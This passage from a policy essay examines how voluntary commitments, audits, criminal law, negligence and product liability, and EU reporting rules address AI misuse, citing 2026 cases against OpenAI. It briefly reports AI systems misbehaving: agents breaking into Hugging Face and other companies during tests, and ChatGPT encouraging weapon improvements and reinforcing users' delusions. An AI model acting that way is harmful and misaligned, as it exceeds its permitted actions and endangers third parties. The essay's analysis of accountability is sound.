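If B restrains misuse, A now gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 by stopping its own restraint and 3 by continuing it. If B has stopped, A gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by stopping and 1 by continuing. Restraint is now the better choice for A in both cases, even though nine in ten breaches go undiscovered.

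The penalty could be a fine, a lost contract or a new law, provided that it harms the company enough. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, it has to exceed 10 times what the company gains by breaking its commitment, and at 1 per cent it has to exceed 100 times that gain. The missing disclosures matter so much because, if outsiders cannot see whether a company protects its model weights, even a severe penalty for failing to do so may not deter it.

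Companies that deal with each other for years have another way to enforce a promise. Suppose that A and B play the same game every year, that each keeps the promise until the other breaks it and never keeps it again after that, and that each values next year's gains at a fraction *d* of this year's. Keeping the promise is worth 3/(1 − *d*), and breaking it is worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), so keeping it is better if *d* is greater than one half. Two patient competitors could therefore hold each other to a promise without government enforcement, as long as each notices when the other breaks it. A company that expects to win a decisive lead next year has less reason to be patient.

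The numbers are based on the assumption that restraint loses a developer more business than it attracts. This may be wrong for a developer that sells mainly to banks, in which case there is no dilemma. The assumption looks more plausible for fraud and deepfakes, whose victims are often not customers. The table does not include these victims' losses. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that a whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so a single careless firm bears only part of the damage.

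### The chemical industry's experiment

American chemical companies tried self-regulation on a large scale from 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Its trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all members had to join.

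The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than a hundred management practices between them. The codes set out what firms had to organise but left the results to them. A firm had to keep reducing waste, for instance, but could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed itself once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not yet expelled any firm for falling short.

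King and Lenox used a compulsory public record of harm, which nobody has for AI misuse. American factories had reported their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987, and the researchers used the reports of 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, for the ten years to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would emit each year. They classed facilities that emitted more than this as poor performers, then compared firms inside and outside the programme.

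Members started out dirtier than other firms in their sectors and improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that some firms used the programme to hide poor performance, since membership made them look like everyone else.

The study's evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement is weaker than its evidence that the program failed to speed it up. The slowdown lost statistical significance when the researchers used a model that removes fixed differences between firms. That model can detect an effect mainly from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier.

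Over the same ten years, toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half. Most of the acceleration in that decline after 1990 came from firms outside Responsible Care, possibly because the programme drew attention to them. Someone who saw only the industry total might well have credited the programme. Readers of AI companies' descriptions of their own progress could make the same mistake, and they have no equivalent of the emissions record to correct it.

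Cunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994) had already called the programme sophisticated but found that it suffered from collective-action problems, where each firm gains by leaving the effort to others. King and Lenox contrast it with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. Nuclear operators therefore knew that a bad report could shut down their plants. They were also few and faced little competition, which would have made cooperation easier even without that threat.

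Responsible Care later became stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by citing a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later concluded that effective schemes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have outsiders check compliance. This is a researcher's interpretation of several industries, and no experiment has separated the effect of the threat from that of the industries' other characteristics. It fits the arithmetic above, since outside checks raise the chance of detection and a regulator can impose the penalty.

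### Speed, flexibility and deceptive promises

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that companies can make them while legislators are still debating, and can revise them quickly. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters that technological change had made an earlier House task force's proposals for AI legislation obsolete. Wang and colleagues, despite their results, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk, and use one approach across several countries.

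Voluntary commitments can also form the basis for later laws. Several developers were already publishing safety plans before California and New York required large developers to do so. In the European Union, developers that sign the voluntary Code of Practice can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Courts may also treat a broken commitment as evidence of negligence.

Some promises are enforceable as soon as a company makes them. American law prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affects their choices. A company does not have to advertise safeguards, but it may be breaking the law if it advertises one it does not have.

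The FTC used this power against Facebook in 2011, accusing it of sharing information that it had told users they could keep private. Facebook settled without paying a fine and accepted an order about its future conduct. After the FTC accused it of breaking the order, Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so serious penalties come only after a second offence.

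This power suits specific AI promises much better than vague ones. "We test every new model for help with biological weapons before release" is either true or false, but the 2023 text's commitment "generally to empowering trust and safety teams" is too vague for anyone to prove false. A cautious lawyer will therefore recommend the vaguer wording, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues want. The law of deception also protects people who relied on the statement, and someone who loses their savings to an AI-written scam has probably never read the developer's promises.

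### A voluntary review with pressure behind it

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order seeking government review of the most capable models before release. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, officials were to develop classified tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. Nothing in the order may be read as creating compulsory licensing.

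The director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models are covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that this gives an intelligence agency a role that could have gone to a civilian standards body. Dent's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in the first week of June that it would take part.

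Officials completed the detailed framework in August, but the White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to the CBS News report *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The main account of how the review worked in its first weeks is *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, by a critic, De Mooy (2026). During that period, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days, and OpenAI limited access to its GPT-5.6 model for two weeks. About a hundred organisations received early access, but nobody published the criteria for choosing them.

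De Mooy thinks companies probably cooperate because resisting would hurt them more. If so, the review is backed by a credible threat, which the 2023 commitments lacked. But the review has no public standard, so a developer cannot work out in advance whether the review will cover its model, what would extend the 30 days, or how to appeal. De Mooy also cites a report that the administration told the government's own AI testing centre to stop publishing its assessments.

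Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a test of hacking ability would help developers train models to pass it and might help attackers too. But De Mooy points out that American export controls have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with classified methods of assessment. The AI review could do the same. De Mooy also proposes that a model go on sale when the review period expires unless officials name a legal power to stop it and give their reasons.

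Without published terms, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has cooperated or whether officials have delayed a model for reasons unrelated to safety. The second concern is reasonable, given the California ruling that the same administration had retaliated against Anthropic. The review's threshold also concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model could be excellent at writing scam messages or digitally undressing people in photographs and still fall outside it.

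### Who may publish what the evaluators find

A second American arrangement relies on outside auditors. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. It is less than 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The companies promised internal controls on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and measures to stop their models hacking other systems in unintended ways. They also promised to bring in an independent external auditor and set up a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the text says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

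In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that nobody announced a means of enforcing it. Asked about misuse, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch offenders, and did not mention the FTC. According to Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the text, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies had scored above average on the 2023 commitments.

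The accord originally had no deadlines, but in early December the six companies agreed to some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December they are to form an internal safety team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, which is an improvement on most of the 2023 promises, but the audit itself has no deadline.

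*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions open. Desai (2026) raises one of them in *Schellman CEO*, asking who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments of this kind and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation. The question is still fair, because the company being audited hires the auditor and its own board receives the report. If the board doesn't share the findings, customers and legislators will know only that an audit took place.

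Two of the signatories have given outsiders more than this. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

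For outside evaluators, the right to publish findings matters more than access to the company's offices. When evaluators can publicly report a weak safeguard, everyone who relies on the company's promises has a better chance of learning that one has been broken. Companies can redact trade secrets and instructions for getting round safeguards without harm, but it is damaging if they can also remove findings that embarrass them. Outsiders cannot easily tell why something was redacted, so it would help if each report stated how much the company had removed and on what grounds. Delaying publication can also do harm, because a warning about a model is much less useful once millions of people are using it.

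Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners have a legal right of entry and work for an authority that can penalise the bank. METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company agreed to have them, and the most they can do is publish their findings. Assessors are also limited by the scope a company agrees to. At OpenAI, an assessor confined to testing models would not have seen the file on Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, or the threshold under which OpenAI did not refer it to the police.

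## Criminal law and civil liability after misuse has happened

When safeguards and promises fail and a user does harm, criminal law can punish the user, and civil law can make somebody compensate the victim. Offenders often have no money, or nobody can find them, so some victims sue the developer instead.

### Crimes that already fit

Most criminal statutes define an offence by what the offender does and intends, regardless of the tool used. In England and Wales, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation to gain something or cause a loss. A phishing email fits that definition whether the sender wrote it or had a chatbot write it. American wire fraud law covers schemes to obtain money by deception over electronic communications, and carries up to 20 years in prison. A person who sends a death threat written by a chatbot has still made a threat.

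Some offences apply before anyone loses money. English law prohibits making or supplying an article, including a computer program, for use in fraud, and a similar offence covers hacking tools. Someone who retrains a model on genuine bank letters and sells it to fraudsters is probably guilty as soon as the sale goes through. The developer of the original model is probably not guilty, because it neither designed the model for fraud nor intended anyone to use it that way.

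AI agents make hacking cases harder. The main American hacking statute punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without authorisation. In a ruling that Techdirt, a technology news site, reported in August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under this statute. Mike Masnick, the site's editor, thinks the difficulty is working out which person. The case is easy if a user tells an agent to break into a competitor's server. But if the user asks only for the competitor's prices and the agent breaks in to get them, the user and the developer may both lack the intent the crime requires.

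### New offences for sexual images

Before May 2025, nearly all American states had passed laws against fake sexual images, but no federal crime specifically covered publishing an intimate image of an adult without consent. The Take It Down Act created one that month. It covers computer-made images of identifiable people as well as real ones, with a maximum sentence of two years, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026 it has also required websites and apps that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not give victims a right to sue whoever made or shared the image, although Curl and Rozenshtein describe it as doing so. A victim who wants damages has to rely on another law.

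In Britain, sharing a fake intimate image without consent was already a crime, but making one of an adult was not. Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create such an image or ask someone else to. Parliament passed the Act in the summer of 2025, but the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) says ministers brought the section into force only after the controversy over Grok. The new offence therefore did not apply when Grok's users were producing thousands of sexualised images an hour, although posting some of them may have broken the earlier law on sharing.

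The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, deals with the tools themselves. Section 72 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, according to a summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* gives a maximum sentence of five years. Section 99 covers "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) says both offences apply to companies as well as individuals.

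When all this takes effect is less clear. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, gives 29 June 2026 for the whole *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), but in the Act's official online text, section 72 is labelled "prospective", meaning it is not yet in force. A notice on the website says its texts can be out of date.

The nudification offence depends on purpose. Under the section headed *Purported intimate image generators*, the offence requires a person to make, adapt or supply a thing "for use as" such a generator. This easily covers an app advertised for undressing people in photographs. It is harder to apply to a general image model that users can prompt to produce the same result, because the developer supplies the model for countless other uses. A prosecutor might argue that a company that knows about this use and continues to supply the model is supplying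 it for that use too, but the wording makes this a difficult argument. The new offence is therefore most effective against small specialist sellers and less of a threat to the company behind a general tool, even if that tool produces far more images.

### Offenders out of reach

A fraud victim often knows nothing about the offender except an email address and the number of an emptied bank account. Police can get a court order for a developer's chat records if they know which company's model the offender used. If the offender ran an open-weight model on their own computer, there may be no such records. Even if investigators identify the offender, that person may be in a country that won't extradite its citizens.

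Police also have too few investigators for the crimes they already record. The British government acknowledged in its 2023 fraud strategy that fraud made up more than 40 per cent of crime in England and Wales but received less than 1 per cent of police resources. AI probably makes the shortage worse, because one person can now write convincingly to thousands of victims in their own languages, and each victim may lose too little to justify an investigation.

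Criminal punishment cannot undo some harms. A prison term does not remove an intimate image from the computers of people who have saved it. In other cases, the offender dies before they can be prosecuted. The Tumbler Ridge shooter died at the scene. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who had talked to ChatGPT for months about his delusions, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025.

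Prosecutors can investigate the developer as well. Rinkerman (2026), a lawyer who writes on chatbot liability, describes a criminal investigation of OpenAI by Florida's attorney general, who has also brought the first lawsuit by a state against the company and Sam Altman. Serious crimes generally require proof of intent, knowledge or recklessness, which is hard to establish against a company whose model answered one user among hundreds of millions. Civil claims have a lower standard of proof, and most do not require intent.

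### The elements of a negligence claim

Negligence means injuring someone by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. A claim against a defendant over someone else's crime can fail on any of these elements.

A **duty of care** usually falls on people who create a danger. The law is much more reluctant to impose one on people who fail to stop somebody else's crime. British Columbia's suit alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. OpenAI could answer that failing to report someone is not the same as endangering others, but that answer is weaker if ChatGPT helped the shooter prepare. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's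 ChatGPT conversations* (2026) cites a Mother Jones report that the chatbot called a 3D-printed ammunition device "super cute" and later suggested how to make it work better.

A duty also depends on what the defendant could have foreseen. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on a case in which two teenagers stole a car that a garage had left unlocked with the keys inside. They crashed, and the passenger suffered a serious brain injury. The court held that the garage owed the passenger no duty, because the evidence showed that theft was foreseeable but did not show that a thief's dangerous driving was. OpenAI is in a weaker position than the garage over Tumbler Ridge, because its software had flagged planning for gun violence and its staff had read the conversations. It has a better argument in a Florida suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In that case, OpenAI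 says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

**Breach** means doing less than a reasonable company would have done. A usage policy or a voluntary commitment can be evidence of what the industry considers reasonable.

**Causation** has two parts. The claimant must first show that the harm would probably not have happened without the breach. If the gunman could have found the same advice on a hobbyist's website, the chatbot's answer may have made no difference. If the complaint is that nobody called the police, the court must estimate what the police would have done.

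The court must then decide whether the user's crime relieves the developer of responsibility. Traditionally, someone else's deliberate crime relieves a defendant of responsibility unless it is the very danger the defendant should have guarded against. In 1975 California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station that had offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another driver off the road, killing him. The station had to pay because its contest encouraged that kind of driving. The case gives claimants only limited help, because murder follows much less naturally from a chatbot's answer than speeding does from a race for a prize.

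Developers can cite a 2023 ruling in which the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided a terrorist attack by letting Islamic State use its ordinary service. The claim rested on an anti-terrorism statute that requires knowing assistance, so the ruling does not settle negligence cases. But the court was clearly unwilling to hold the supplier of a general service responsible for everything its customers do with it.

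**Damage** is simple to prove after a shooting but much harder to prove after a fraud, because courts often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial loss when the defendant had no dealings with the victim. The law also restricts claims for distress alone, such as a victim's distress at finding a fake nude picture of themselves. Negligence law therefore helps victims of rare, violent misuse much more than it helps victims of scams.

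### What a missing safeguard costs

An American judge, Learned Hand, proposed a test for breach in a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose. A precaution is reasonable, and omitting it negligent, if its cost *B* is less than the reduction it brings in the probability of harm, Δ*p*, multiplied by the size of the harm, *L*:

*B* < Δ*p* × *L*

Suppose that a safeguard costs 2 million dollars and cuts the chance of a 500 million dollar harm by one percentage point. The expected saving is

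0.01 × 500 million = 5 million

If a safeguard costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, a company that omits it is negligent. A company that knows it would have to pay for the whole harm will install the safeguard out of self-interest.

A company that can pay only 100 million dollars would go bankrupt whether the harm was 100 million or 500 million, so its own expected saving from the safeguard is 0.01 × 100 million = 1 million, half what the safeguard costs. Omitting it would still be legally negligent, but the company is financially better off taking the risk.

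| Most the company can pay | Its own expected saving | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 5 million | It installs the safeguard |
| 200 million | 2 million | It has no reason to prefer either |
| 100 million | 1 million | It leaves the safeguard out |

A rich company can also have an incentive to leave the safeguard out if victims rarely win. If only one claim in three succeeds, the first company's expected saving from the safeguard drops from 5 million to about 1.7 million, so it too leaves the safeguard out. In this example, the company has no financial incentive to add the safeguard once victims' chance of success falls below 40 per cent.

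The largest developers could pay 500 million dollars, but many smaller ones could not, and no developer could pay for a pandemic. A court also never learns that a safeguard would have cut the risk by exactly one percentage point. It hears experts disagree about the risk after the disaster has happened, when almost any precaution looks worth the money.

Mandatory insurance can restore the incentive. If the law requires the smaller company to insure against the full 500 million, and the premium equals the expected loss, spending 2 million on the safeguard lowers the premium by 5 million. The company would be unlikely to buy that much cover voluntarily, because most of the benefit would go to victims it could not have paid without insurance.

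This works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard exists and is effective. Otherwise, the insurer will charge the same premium either way, and the company will save nothing by installing the safeguard, whereas without insurance it would have saved 1 million.

American nuclear operators must carry insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared pool. Together these provide about 16 billion dollars. Their insurers cover a fairly small number of plants, which they can inspect and which have decades of records. AI insurers have little loss history for setting prices, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims in the same week. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A law that made AI insurance compulsory might therefore need a public fund behind it, at least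 until insurers learned to price the risk.

### When the product is at fault

Unlike negligence, product liability concerns the product rather than the company's conduct. A claimant has to show that a defect in the product caused the harm, but in many cases need not show carelessness. A design may be defective if a reasonable alternative would have been safer. In California, bystanders can sue as well as buyers. This matters to the estate of Suzanne Adams, which describes her in its lawsuit as an "innocent third party who never used ChatGPT" (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). Makers also have to allow for foreseeable misuse, so a carmaker can't defend a weak door on the grounds that drivers are not supposed to crash.

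It is less certain that a chatbot is a product. The law has usually treated ideas and advice differently from goods. In 2025, a federal judge let claims about the app's design go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old in Florida. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of notes from George Mason University, concludes from the case that a chatbot may count as a product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the point.

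Even if a chatbot counts as a product, the claimant needs a plausible safer design. A model's ability to write a persuasive letter for a fraudster is unlikely to count as a defect, because a model that couldn't write persuasive letters would be of little use. A missing safeguard is a more plausible defect. For example, a claimant could argue that the software should have recognised a banned user, and point to a competitor's software that does.

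Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects American platforms. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, such as a defamatory message that a user posts on a social network. But the statute counts anyone who helps create information, even "in part", as a provider of it, and a chatbot composes its answers. To use the protection, OpenAI would have to argue that ChatGPT merely rearranges what users and websites supply, which seems a weak description of advice written for one person about one device. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question. Section 230 still protects a social network when someone posts an AI-made image there, subject to the removal duty in the Take It Down Act.

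OpenAI has raised free speech as a separate defence in the Florida State University case, and the widow of one of the victims replied that the First Amendment can't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The judge in *Garcia* declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. The radio station's First Amendment defence failed in 1975.

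The European Union's new Product Liability Directive removes part of this uncertainty. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

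Under one article of the directive, a company's liability is not reduced because another person's act contributed to the damage, so a developer can't lower what it owes by blaming the criminal who misused its model. But the claimant still has to prove a defect, or the court has to presume one, and criminal misuse does not by itself make a model defective.

The directive does not cover purely financial loss, so it offers fraud victims no more than negligence law does. Its preamble also says that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held under the previous directive that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, although a reader had been injured by following its advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. European courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's harmful answer is a fault in software or more like the newspaper's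 advice.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Many suits against OpenAI concern harm to its users rather than misuse. In February 2026, California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought twelve of them before one judge. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes this as a move from isolated complaints to large-scale product litigation. The claimants mainly allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions or encouraged suicide. The twelve include the Adams case, *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, which comes closer to misuse because the user, Soelberg, killed his mother. But the estate alleges that ChatGPT turned him against her, not that he set out to use it against her.

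OpenAI will probably contest causation in other cases as it has in one of the suicide cases, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. The company said that ChatGPT had told Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In a case over a shooting, OpenAI could make the same argument by pointing to the gunman's earlier interest in violence.

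Soelberg's estate has also sued, in federal court. According to Courthouse News, Judge Seeborg let that case proceed alongside the Adams case because he doubted that one would resolve the other. He wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to other people is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm. A victory for the user's family would therefore not guarantee one for the family of the person he killed.

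The Tumbler Ridge litigation is the largest test of liability for a user's crime. Thirty new claims in September 2026 brought the total to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). David Eby, British Columbia's premier, blamed the increase on OpenAI leaving mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, says it walked away*, 2026). OpenAI then filed dozens of motions asking the California court to dismiss the suits. It argues that the witnesses and records are in British Columbia and that courts there are better placed to apply the province's law (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Some of this is plainly true, but OpenAI's leaders decided not to call the police, and the company has its headquarters in California.

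On 3 December Judge Corley ordered that the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT be released on 8 December. OpenAI had wanted all of them kept secret, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and an American statute on stored communications. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that OpenAI had not shown that the statute applied to ChatGPT. Advice on making weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now. The judge said a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to a user who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems, so the cases concern the product's behaviour as well as OpenAI's failure to contact others.

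One court has acted to prevent a feared crime. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she believed that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days a California judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a hearing in May and to give her lawyers his chat records, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account the day before she sued, when it first learned of the situation. Her law firm, Edelson, says that the man had faced four felony charges and that a court had found him incompetent to stand trial. The court could act quickly because the woman knew who threatened her and which chatbot he used, and few victims of misuse know either in advance.

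California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an attack by OpenAI's own agents rather than misuse. Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the public, and says its safety promises were deceptive. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

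OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had breached three companies during security tests. If the deception claim succeeds, it could give states a way to act on broken safety promises, including promises about misuse, without first finding an injured person. The case will not decide whether a developer is liable for a user's crimes.

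### Proposals to widen or narrow liability

A California law in force since January 2026 prevents companies that develop, modify or use AI from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The law will probably matter more for agents than for chatbots, because chatbot developers are more likely to blame the user than the AI.

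Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, states and the federal government sue over defective designs and missing warnings. That would settle the question *Garcia* left open, but it would not determine when a user's crime relieves the developer of responsibility, which is the main difficulty in a misuse case.

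In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers rely on their tools, provided the developers publish information about how the tools work. The proposal concerns errors, so it would make little difference to victims of fraud. A proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules was a broader threat to state law. The California Attorney General opposed the ban, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025.

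Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, are preparing bills that may clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The report identifies no specific bill. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made fault easier to prove. National law therefore still governs claims that fall outside the new product rules.

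### How well courts adapt

Good evidence suggests that courts can handle AI without new rules. Judges have applied ordinary product law to a chatbot, emergency powers to a stalking case and rules on open justice to OpenAI's records. California's attorney general has told AI companies in two formal advisories that existing state law binds them. Courts also work from injuries that have actually happened, whereas a liability rule written by a legislature in 2022 would probably not have covered a chatbot's conversations with a lonely teenager.

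Lawsuits are slow, though. California counties and cities sued paint manufacturers over lead in 2000, also for public nuisance, and settled for $305 million in 2019. Almost ten months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the court was still deciding which documents the public could see. Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI had already announced looser criteria for calling the police, under pressure from ministers and the press. The prospect of lawsuits may have contributed to that change, but it did not result from a court judgment. A ruling in 2029 about the ChatGPT of 2025 might have little relevance to the models in use by then.

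Proof is a more serious obstacle than delay because it affects which victims can sue. A claimant needs the conversations, the alerts, the version of the model that gave the answers and some idea of what a better safeguard would have done. The company holds nearly all of this. American courts can order it to hand over documents, but the claimant must first know which chatbot was involved. The families in Tumbler Ridge know because journalists found out about the banned account. Someone who has lost their savings to an AI-written scam email has no way to discover which model wrote it, and the EU's disclosure rules help only once the claimant can name a company.

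Secrecy limits what other victims and companies learn. A company that expects to lose can settle before trial, and it usually asks for confidentiality in return for the money. The family may well be right to accept, since a trial could take years and end in defeat. But the settlement sets no precedent, and other developers do not find out which safeguard failed. Corley's order shows that a judge can refuse secrecy for documents filed with the court. The order does not cover unfiled records, and a settlement can end a case before the parties file them.

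## Laws that require developers to assess and report misuse risks

Several recent laws require the largest developers to produce some of the evidence about misuse risks before any harm occurs, whereas someone who sues a developer has to obtain it from the company afterward. Each law sets a threshold, usually an amount of computing power. A developer above it must assess how people could misuse its models, write a plan to limit the risks, and publish the plan or file it with an authority. The developer must also report serious incidents within a fixed number of days, and it faces a penalty if it fails to meet any of these requirements.

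No legislature has decided how much help with a biological weapon is too much for a chatbot to give, so developers set that limit themselves, just as OpenAI chose its own threshold for calling the police. European officials can tell a developer that its limit is wrong, while American officials can mostly only check that the company kept to it. In car safety law, by contrast, government engineers decide how well a car must protect the dummy in a crash test, and a maker can't sell a car that falls short.

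### Which models the EU covers

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those that pose "systemic risk", which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society from a model's advanced capabilities. Nobody can measure that risk directly, so the Act uses training computation as a proxy and presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

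A common approximation for the computation *C* needed to train a language model is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the duties apply, although a fraudster would hardly notice the difference between the two models.

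The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. A majority of the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, can prompt a designation by raising an alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The developer of a model above the threshold can try to persuade the Commission that the model is an exception.

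Companies that adapt someone else's model are mostly exempt from these duties. The Commission's guidelines treat them as the developer of a new model only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and retraining a model to write like a bank takes a tiny fraction of that. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply.

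### What the EU requires about misuse

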